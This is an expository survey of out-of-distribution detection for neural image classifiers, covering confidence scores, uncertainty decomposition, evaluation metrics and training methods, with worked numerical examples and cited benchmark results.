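# First-order confidence and second-order uncertainty in detecting unfamiliar inputs to neural classifiers

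## Confidence in a class and uncertainty about that confidence

A neural classifier is a network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a probability for each class in a fixed list. Engineers often use the largest probability to decide whether to act on the classifier's answer or pass the input to a person. However, that number does not show how well founded it is. A photograph may get 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog" because the animal really could be either, or because the training data held nothing like that photograph. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying unfamiliar inputs. Some methods use the class probabilities themselves, some check for signs that those probabilities are uncertain, and others measure how far the input lies from the training data.

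### Two coins

Two coins illustrate the same gap. One is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. The other has never been tossed, and its bias could be anything. The sensible probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this pair to explain the philosopher James M. Joyce's distinction between the balance of evidence, which is even for both coins, and its weight, which is considerable for the fair coin and nil for the untossed one. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who made the same point when he called ignorance of the chances and knowledge that they are equal "two quite different states of knowledge".

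If every bias of the untossed coin is equally likely at the start, one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, while for the fair coin it stays at 1/2. The difference is larger over long runs. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* repeats Henry Kyburg's observation that if heads has probability 1/2 and the tosses are independent, a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads with probability above 0.999. That is right for the fair coin but absurd for a coin about which nobody knows anything. If every bias is equally likely, so is every number of heads, and the probability of landing in that range is only about 0.004.

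Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the algebra. Let α be the coin's probability of heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is the average of α, weighted by the observer's belief in each value. If belief is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is ∫α dα = 1/2. It is also 1/2 if the observer is certain that α = 1/2. This average is adequate for a bet on one toss, but it doesn't show how widely belief was spread. Philosophers disagree about the remedy. Some represent belief by a set of probabilities, which would be {0.5} for the fair coin and the whole interval [0, 1] for the coin of unknown bias. Defenders of a single probability function reply that it already captures the difference, because new tosses would change the observer's belief by different amounts in the two cases. Much of the machine-learning work keeps ordinary probability and adds a second level, a probability distribution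 over α.

*Data uncertainty*, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities. *Model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from the learner's incomplete knowledge of those probabilities. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates the difference with a coin. A thousand flips would teach someone a good deal about the coin's bias, but the next flip would be as random as ever. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of model uncertainty that involves no randomness, which is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili would consider both answers equally likely, and a dictionary would remove that uncertainty.

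The source of a classifier's uncertainty matters when the system can abstain, or when its builders can collect more labelled examples, since more examples reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty. It may not matter if the classifier must always answer. Data uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs and classes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the learner sees one feature but separate cleanly when it sees two.

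### From coins to a classifier

Most neural classifiers reach their probabilities in stages, which Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write out as follows. The body of the network turns an input x into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x). A final linear layer turns the features into one unnormalised score per class, the *logits*: z = Wφ(x) + b, where W and b are learned weights. The *softmax* function then makes the logits positive and scales them to sum to one:

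p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

For example, softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability, the usual measure of *first-order confidence*, which is how strongly the prediction favours its top class.

Three probabilities that sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle, the *simplex*. A corner stands for certainty in one class and the centre for one third each. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, use this picture to show what a single point leaves out. Suppose an engineer trains several networks on the same three classes, each from a different random start, and gives all of them the same image. Each network contributes one point. For a clear photograph of a cat, the points bunch at the cat corner. For a distant silhouette that could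 be any of the three animals, they bunch at the centre: the networks agree that the image is a toss-up. For a bus, which belongs to none of the classes, they should ideally scatter over the whole triangle, because nothing in training fixed the answer there. Invented numbers for three networks make the problem visible (probabilities in the order cat, dog, fox):

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C | Average |
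|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.96, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Silhouette | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Bus | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The silhouette and the bus have the same average, just as the two coins had the same 0.5, and only the spread of the points distinguishes them. Malinin and Gales present this spread as a design goal. They write that with tens of millions of parameters, it is hard to guarantee that networks which agree near the training data will disagree far from it, so three real networks might well all label the bus a cat.

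Each network's triple in the table is a *first-order prediction*, a probability distribution over the classes, and so is the average. A *second-order distribution* is a probability distribution over first-order predictions, so it is defined over the whole triangle. An ensemble of networks gives a few samples from such a distribution, while other networks output one directly, usually from the Dirichlet family. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) interprets the second-order distribution as the learner's state of knowledge about one input, so a more concentrated distribution means the learner is more certain about the true class probabilities. *Second-order uncertainty* is uncertainty about which first-order prediction is correct. Most numerical measures of it are built from entropy, which measures how flat a distribution is.

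### Why the two pairs of terms do not line up

"First-order" and "second-order" describe the form of an output, so they are not synonyms for "data uncertainty" and "model uncertainty", which describe the cause of the uncertainty.

The softmax output of a single network has the form of a first-order prediction. It would express data uncertainty exactly if training recovered the true class probabilities, but training generally does not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate two reasons: the chosen type of model may be unable to express the true probabilities, and a finite training set may not lead to the best model of that type. (They use "model uncertainty" only for the first reason, which is narrower than the usage above.) In both cases, the error becomes part of the predicted probabilities. If the true probabilities for an image are 0.7 and 0.3 and the network returns 0.95 and 0.05, the excess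 confidence does not come from the clarity of the image. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of EfficientNet, an image classifier that wrongly labelled one test picture "typewriter keyboard" with probability 0.83 and another "stone wall" with 0.88. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that a single probabilistic model cannot represent uncertainty about its own predicted distribution.

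Errors of this kind can also lower confidence, which is why a plain softmax output can work as a detector at all. Some training methods aim for this effect. Malinin and Gales describe networks trained to give flat outputs on unfamiliar examples. A flat output from such a network is a useful warning, but it could also come from a familiar input on which the classes overlap. A second-order distribution carries information about both kinds of uncertainty, since the points have a location on the triangle as well as a spread.

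Other detectors use neither level and instead measure how far an input, or its feature vector φ(x), lies from the training examples, or how densely the training data fill the region around it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat low density as a proxy for model uncertainty because a flexible learner can draw the class boundary almost anywhere in an empty region without contradicting any training example. The proxy is imperfect, since an input can lie far from the training data where every plausible boundary would give it the same label.

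### The detection task and how researchers score it

*In-distribution* inputs come from the distribution that produced the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs do not. In the widely used benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a detector built on top of the classifier computes a score S(x) for each input x and flags the input as OOD when the score reaches a threshold λ. In practice, inputs in the benchmark are labeled as in-distribution or OOD by their class. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes from airplane to truck, a picture of an apple is OOD because apples are not one of those classes.

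This leaves open how a detector should treat an unusual picture of a known class. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *semantic shift*, in which new classes appear, from *covariate shift*, in which the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. Most of the field wants detectors to catch only semantic shift. As Zhang and colleagues remark, a dog in a blurry picture is still a dog, and a good classifier should label it as one. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where operators may want the system to refuse any input that departs from the training data.

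Existing detectors do not distinguish new classes from changes in appearance very well. *ImageNet* is a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, and *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tests detectors on pictures from outside those classes. Three detectors rated one familiar image as more in-distribution than 99% of the new-class pictures. After a modest change in the image's appearance, which altered neither its label nor the network's prediction, the figure fell to 84% for one detector and to between 61% and 62% for the other two. A high out-of-distribution score may therefore reflect an unusual style rather than an unknown object.

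Benchmarks also sort OOD data by difficulty. *Near-OOD* data differ from the training data only in class, while *far-OOD* data, according to *OpenOOD* (2022), also have an obvious covariate shift. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which are also sets of small object photographs, as near-OOD data, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD data. They found no clear way to judge nearness by meaning for the thousand classes of ImageNet, so they grouped its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Low scores on "near" data for ImageNet therefore partly result from the grouping.

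Published results mostly report two metrics. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher detection score than a random in-distribution one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *In or Out?* (2023) defines *FPR95* as the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

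A small example shows how they work. Let the detection score be one minus the largest class probability, and suppose the test has 20 familiar images and 10 unfamiliar ones:

| Score | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2 |

A system that accepts every image with a score up to 0.30 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images, which is 95%. It also accepts three of the 10 unfamiliar images, those at 0.20, so FPR95 is 30%. AUROC is the fraction of the 200 pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image in which the unfamiliar image has the higher score. This is true of 30 + 95 + 40 = 165 pairs, so AUROC is 0.825.

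FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found that some papers treat in-distribution inputs as the positive class, others treat OOD inputs as positive, and a few do not say which. Zhang and colleagues use the reversed convention, with OOD inputs as positive. The detector must then catch at least 95% of the unfamiliar images, and FPR95 is the percentage of familiar images flagged by mistake. In the example, the threshold has to drop to 0.20 to catch all ten unfamiliar images. This flags 10 of the 20 familiar images, so the same detector's FPR95 becomes 50%, while its AUROC does not change.

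### Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

*Selective prediction* is a different task that often uses the same scores. The classifier answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise, and a good confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A selective classifier should abstain on the silhouette described earlier, because any answer has about a two-in-three chance of being wrong, but an OOD detector should accept it as an ordinary picture of a known class. A selective classifier should also abstain on a blurry picture of a dog that the network misclassifies as a cat, though most benchmarks count that picture as a familiar input.

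How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects that papers on OOD detection often claim to catch a classifier's mistakes but then test against an "outlier" label that has no connection to whether the classifier was right. The objection is fair when preventing mistakes is the stated aim. But an input from a new class belongs to none of the classes the classifier can choose from, so accepting it is always a mistake, and OOD detection covers at least that part of the problem.

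A score can do well at detecting OOD inputs but poorly at predicting errors, or the reverse. Shin and Kim report that detectors designed to find OOD inputs from the feature vector consistently do worse than the maximum softmax probability at predicting errors. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet and found that a single ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but that ensembles and some other methods clearly beat it at detecting far-OOD images. The better training method can also depend on the task. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one network in the standard way on CIFAR-100 and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but the standard network was better at ranking its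 own errors.

Li and colleagues conclude that a deployed system should use one score to decide whether the input is familiar and another to decide whether to trust the label, and should accept a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds. In their experiments, adding the OOD score to the maximum softmax probability helped considerably on far-OOD data but only a little on near-OOD data.

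## Detection scores from a single predicted distribution

The simplest OOD detectors turn a classifier's logits for an image into a single number. They need no second network and no record of the training data, so they serve as baselines for more elaborate methods.

### Five scores from one set of logits

The oldest of these scores is the maximum softmax probability, max_c p_c. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* for detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs. When they fed random noise to a classifier trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, its average confidence was 91%, which is far too high as a probability of being right. But detection depends only on how inputs are ranked, and real digits mostly got even higher confidence, so the AUROC was 0.90. The ranking was worse when the unfamiliar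 data resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC on blog text was only 0.61.

*Softmax entropy* uses all the probabilities:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The entropy of a predicted distribution is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same probability. The predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum probability, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 nats.

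Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced *ODIN*, which adds two steps to the maximum softmax probability. It divides the logits by a large number T, the temperature, and it changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

S(x; T) = max_c exp(z_c/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T))

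The detector then uses S(x̃; T) as its score. The gradient ∇_x gives the direction in which each pixel changes, and ε sets the size of the change. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have larger gradients, so the same small change raises their scores more than those of unfamiliar images.

The *maximum logit*, max_c z_c, skips the softmax altogether. The *energy score*, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits:

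E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Low energy indicates a familiar input. (In some networks that predict a Dirichlet distribution, the sum inside the logarithm is the distribution's precision.)

The table shows each score for the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier cat, dog and fox example, and for the same logits with 10 added to each. The ODIN row covers only the temperature step, because the pixel step depends on the whole network.

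| Score | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 12, 11, 10 | Sign of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.67 | 0.67 | low |
| Softmax entropy | 0.83 | 0.83 | high |
| ODIN, T = 1000 | 0.3337 | 0.3337 | low |
| Maximum logit | 2 | 12 | low |
| Energy | −2.41 | −12.41 | high |

Adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. The first three scores are therefore the same for both inputs. The maximum logit and the energy differ, because they depend on the overall level of the logits.

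Liu and colleagues write the relation as log max_c p_c = max_c z_c + E(x). In the first column, this gives 2 − 2.41 = −0.41, the logarithm of 0.67. Familiar images tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, so the two partly cancel when added. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

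They also argue that energy is aligned with the density of the training data, because training raises the logit of the correct class and so lowers the energy of training images. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the usual training loss, −log p for the correct class, does not change when a constant is added to all of an image's logits. The loss falls as the correct class's logit rises above the others, but it does not itself fix the logits' overall level, which energy depends on. Whether familiar images have lower energy therefore has to be checked by experiment.

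### How the scores handle similar classes

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) give a more concrete reason to prefer logits. A classifier with many similar classes may split its probability among several of them, which makes a familiar image seem unfamiliar.

Suppose a classifier has a thousand classes. A photograph of a husky gets a logit of 12 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for every other class, so its maximum probability is 0.50. An unfamiliar object gets a logit of 9 for one class and 0 for the rest, so its maximum probability is 0.89. Maximum probability therefore ranks the object as more familiar than the husky. The maximum logit (12 against 9) and the energy (−12.7 against −9.1) rank them correctly, as does the maximum softmax probability at a high temperature. Liang and colleagues show that at high temperatures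 the softmax score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is about 12 for the husky and 9 for the object.

On CIFAR-10, which has only ten fairly distinct classes, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.901 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.902 for the maximum logit. On Places365, which has 365 classes of scene photographs, switching from the maximum softmax probability to the maximum logit raised the average from 0.760 to 0.858. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of new kinds of scene, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

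Reducing a classifier's output to a single number loses information. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of an image that a digit classifier labels "2". Its logit for 2 is fairly ordinary, but its logits for 0 and 8 are unusual for a 2. The maximum logit does not capture that pattern, but a search for similar logit vectors among the training data can use it.

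In early tests, ODIN helped much less when the new classes came from the same collection as the training classes. With a DenseNet, a type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10, it cut FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures from 34.7% to 4.3%. With a Wide ResNet, another type, it cut FPR95 on the same test from 38.9% to 23.4%. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 20, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

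ODIN also needs values for T and ε. Liang and colleagues, who introduced ODIN, chose them separately for each OOD dataset using 1,000 images held out from it, and report that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter much. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) replaced this procedure with one that needs no OOD data, since the builders of a real system do not know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. The energy score has nothing to tune. In the 2020 comparison by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 51.0% for the maximum softmax probability, 35.7% for ODIN and 33.0% for energy. AUROC differed far less, at 0.909 for the softmax score and 0.919 for energy, and energy did worse than softmax on two of the six test sets.

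### Why confidence can be high far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network becomes almost certain about almost any input if the input is scaled up far enough. ReLU networks are a common kind of network built from units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

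For all inputs that activate the same units, such a network computes one linear function plus constants, z = Vx + a. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that αx moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that outer region, the logit of class c is

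z_c(αx) = α(v_c · x) + a_c

where v_c is the row of V for that class. The gap between the top logit and every other logit now grows in proportion to α, so the probability of the top class approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two rows of V are identical in a region, and it holds for almost every x.

For example, if v_c · x is 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for three classes, with no constants, the top probability is 0.37 at α = 1, 0.67 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100, even though increasing α adds no new evidence for the class.

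A fixed temperature T does not solve this, because a larger α produces the same certainty. The maximum logit and the energy do not solve it in general either. If v_c · x is positive for the top class, the maximum logit rises without limit and the energy falls without limit as α grows, so the input appears more and more familiar under both scores.

Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid because pixel values have a fixed range, which is also why the theorem does not apply directly to images. But when the team brought the scaled noise back into the valid range, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. The team also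 searched near noise images for versions that would get high confidence. On these, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.035, meaning the network was nearly always more confident on the noise than on real photographs.

The problem comes from the ReLU design, and not all classifiers have it. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from those examples.

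### Why the scores still work fairly well

If softmax confidence held no information about unfamiliarity, the score's AUROC would be about 0.5. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) notes that softmax confidence usually scores between 0.75 and 0.99, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

Unfamiliar inputs can receive low confidence partly because of how the decision boundaries, the surfaces in feature space where two classes tie, are arranged. Training pushes the classes into tight clusters as far apart as possible. The weight vectors of the final layer end up similar in length and evenly spread in direction, so that with K classes the cosine of the angle between any two is about −1/(K − 1). This leaves a large low-confidence region between the clusters, where unfamiliar inputs can land.

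Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the final weight vectors matters by training a small network on three MNIST digits, with those vectors either fixed in various positions or free to train. The OOD data was Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Every arrangement reached about 99.5% accuracy on the digits, but only the evenly spread and the freely trained vectors gave a high AUROC. A network's accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to how well its confidence detects unfamiliar inputs.

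If the weight vectors are exactly evenly spread and there are no bias terms, the logits for every image sum to zero, so the full set of probabilities determines the logits. Any advantage of the maximum logit or the energy over the maximum probability must then come from how they treat the runner-up classes, as in the husky example, and not from the additive constant that softmax discards.

Boundaries alone would not help if unfamiliar inputs landed inside the clusters or beyond them. The second reason is that deep layers act as filters. They respond to the patterns that distinguish the training classes, and an unfamiliar image usually contains few of those patterns or contains them in odd combinations. Ignoring constants, the logit of class c is

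z_c = ‖w_c‖ ‖φ(x)‖ cos θ_c

where θ_c is the angle between the feature vector φ(x) and the class's weight vector w_c. Weak patterns give a short feature vector, which flattens the softmax just as a higher temperature would. Odd combinations give a vector that points towards no class in particular, which also lowers confidence when the weights are evenly spread.

To check the filtering, Pearce and colleagues shrank MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black-or-white pixels, trained a network on them and then drew more than 100 million random patterns from the 2^81 possible ones. The patterns that the network classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all had features that resembled digits.

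This helps explain why two-dimensional plots make softmax look so bad. With two input numbers, there are hardly any patterns to filter, and the obvious way to make an outlier is to move a training point further out, as in the proof by Hein and colleagues. Doing the same to a photograph makes it brighter, but unfamiliar photographs are usually not brighter versions of familiar ones.

The remaining failures have more than one cause. Pearce and colleagues trained standard ResNet-18 networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. Softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884, and a density model fitted to the same final-layer features had 0.926. Pearce and colleagues attribute the difference of 0.042 to the softmax layer, either because unfamiliar inputs landed in high-confidence regions or because ambiguous familiar inputs also had low confidence. They attribute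 the remaining 0.074 below a perfect score to *feature overlap*, in which the network gives familiar and unfamiliar images nearly the same features, so that no score computed from those features can reliably separate them.

How much of the detection error is attributed to the features rather than the softmax layer depends on the accuracy of the density model, and a better model would attribute more of it to the softmax. The split also varies by dataset, with the softmax layer accounting for more of the error than feature overlap on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but less on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

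Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then adapted to satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or bean plants detected unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.995 for entropy and about 1.000 for the density model. But telling satellite images from pets is easy, and Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax confidence may work less well when the OOD data are not an arbitrary, unrelated dataset.

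### Training that changes the signal

The methods so far leave the classifier alone. Another approach is to train it so that its outputs respond to unfamiliar inputs. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) added a term to the loss that lowers confidence on artificial outliers from an image generator. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that large collections of real images work well and are simpler to obtain. In *outlier exposure*, the classifier trains on labelled familiar images x and unlabelled outliers x′ with the loss

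−log p_y(x) + λ · [−(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′)]

The first term is the usual one for the correct class y. The second term, weighted by λ, is smallest when the K class probabilities for the outlier are all equal.

For CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, after the team had removed the CIFAR images from it. The test sets were separate from the outliers. These are the average AUROC figures for the maximum softmax probability:

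| Training data | Before outlier exposure | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 | 0.665 | 0.906 |

The effect extended to images quite different from the training outliers. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis and street-view letters.

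The benefit of training on outliers depends on which outliers are used. When the same team used images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything new. Hein and colleagues had more success with smoothed noise, especially when they searched near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trained on that. Their CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.850 to 0.981. The method did not help on CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training data, and AUROC there went from 0.856 to 0.852.

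Liu and colleagues also used the energy in training, penalising familiar images whose energy was above one limit and outliers whose energy was below another. On CIFAR-100, this gave an average FPR95 of 47.6%, compared with 58.1% for outlier exposure with the softmax score.

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, tried to obtain a better signal without any outliers. They gave the network an extra output c between 0 and 1, meant to represent its confidence. They compare the training to an exam in which students can buy hints. During training, the program mixes the predicted probabilities p with the correct answer y, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

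p′ = c · p + (1 − c) · y

The loss is −log p′ for the true class, plus a penalty of −λ log c for the hint. Suppose λ is 0.5. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.1, lowering c from 1 to 0.5 reduces the total loss from 2.30 to 0.94. If it gives the true class 0.9, the same change raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.40. Lowering c reduces the loss only when the prediction is bad, so the network should learn to output a low c when it is likely to be wrong.

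c tended to drift towards 1 for every image, so DeVries and Taylor adjust λ during training to keep the average penalty for low confidence near a fixed target. They also need difficult training images, because the network learns low confidence from its mistakes. A more fundamental problem is that all of these mistakes are on familiar inputs, and the loss doesn't specify what c should be for an image unlike any of them.

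Later tests support this concern for larger problems. In the outlier exposure experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, learned confidence had a higher average AUROC than the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 (0.869 against 0.844) but a lower one on Tiny ImageNet (0.634 against 0.653). Also training the confidence output on real outliers raised the Tiny ImageNet figure to 0.906. In the maximum-logit study by Hendrycks and colleagues, learned confidence averaged 0.311 on Places365, far worse than chance, while the maximum softmax probability averaged 0.760.

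### Where the baselines stand in 2025 and 2026

On large image sets, these scores are useful but far from solving the problem. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested the energy score on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. AUROC was 0.906 on iNaturalist (plant and animal photographs), 0.887 on textures and 0.891 on OpenImage-O (varied pictures), but only 0.797 and 0.721 on the near-OOD sets NINCO and SSB-hard. LogitGap, a newer score that also uses only the logits, had the best overall average in the comparison.

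*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that softmax, ODIN, energy and distance-based scores do well on CIFAR and ImageNet but deteriorate when all the training images come from one narrow field, such as medical imaging, remote sensing or industrial inspection. Researchers still use the energy score in such fields. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease images, treats it as an improvement on the softmax score that requires no extra work. The study also tests energy training, using limits derived from the energies of held-out familiar and unfamiliar images.

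No single score is best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on several datasets and types of network. Simple probability scores were best at predicting errors. For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest on near-OOD data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the data grew less familiar. The paper also cites an experiment in which Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, and found that no detector was best for every recipe.

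Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detection scores would suit a given network from the arrangement of its final-layer features and weights, using no out-of-distribution data from that network. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18. The best score on the predicted shortlist closed 55–80% of the average gap between always using the strongest single score and using the best score available in each case.

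## Dividing total uncertainty into data uncertainty and model uncertainty

The silhouette and the bus had the same averaged prediction, so telling them apart requires measuring how much the networks' predictions differ. The standard method divides the entropy of the averaged prediction, called the *total uncertainty*, into a part that comes from the individual predictions and a part that comes from the differences between them.

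### The entropy identity

Suppose M networks see the same image. Network m gives class c the probability p_m(c), and p̄(c) is the average of these probabilities over the networks. The total uncertainty is

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) log p̄(c)

The p̄(c) in front of the logarithm is an average over networks, so the whole expression is one too:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m [−Σ_c p_m(c) log p̄(c)]

Now replace log p̄(c) with log p_m(c) − log(p_m(c)/p̄(c)). This gives

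H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_c p_m(c) log(p_m(c)/p̄(c))

The term with H(p_m) is the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the other term, the sum over classes is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of network m's prediction from the average prediction, written KL(p_m ‖ p̄). It is zero if the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Its average over the networks is the *mutual information*, so total uncertainty equals average entropy plus mutual information. The same identity holds for a continuous second-order distribution, such as a Dirichlet, with integrals in place of the averages.

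Suppose you pick one of the networks at random and draw a label from its prediction. Mutual information is the average drop in the label's entropy when you learn which network you picked. It is called mutual because it also equals the average information that the label gives about the network. With two networks, it therefore cannot exceed one bit.

The identity holds algebraically for any set of predictions. Treating average entropy as data uncertainty and mutual information as model uncertainty is an interpretation. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) credits it to Yarin Gal's 2016 thesis. The reasoning is that if one network is right but nobody knows which, finding out would remove the disagreement and leave only that network's entropy.

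### Two networks and four images

Suppose two networks distinguish cats from dogs. The table gives invented probabilities for "cat", with the entropies in bits.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Average | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Silhouette | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bus | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
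| Fox | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The silhouette and the bus both have a total uncertainty of one bit, but only the bus has any mutual information.

The fox is as unfamiliar as the bus, but both networks classify it as a cat. Their predictions are the same as for the clear cat, so no score computed from those predictions can separate the two images. Alamri and colleagues add a term called *grounding* for this kind of error. When entropy is the measure of uncertainty, grounding is the KL divergence of the averaged prediction from the true class probabilities. If the right prediction for the fox were 0.5, the grounding term would be 0.71 bits, the same as the mutual information for the bus. But nobody can calculate this term for a new image without knowing the true probabilities.

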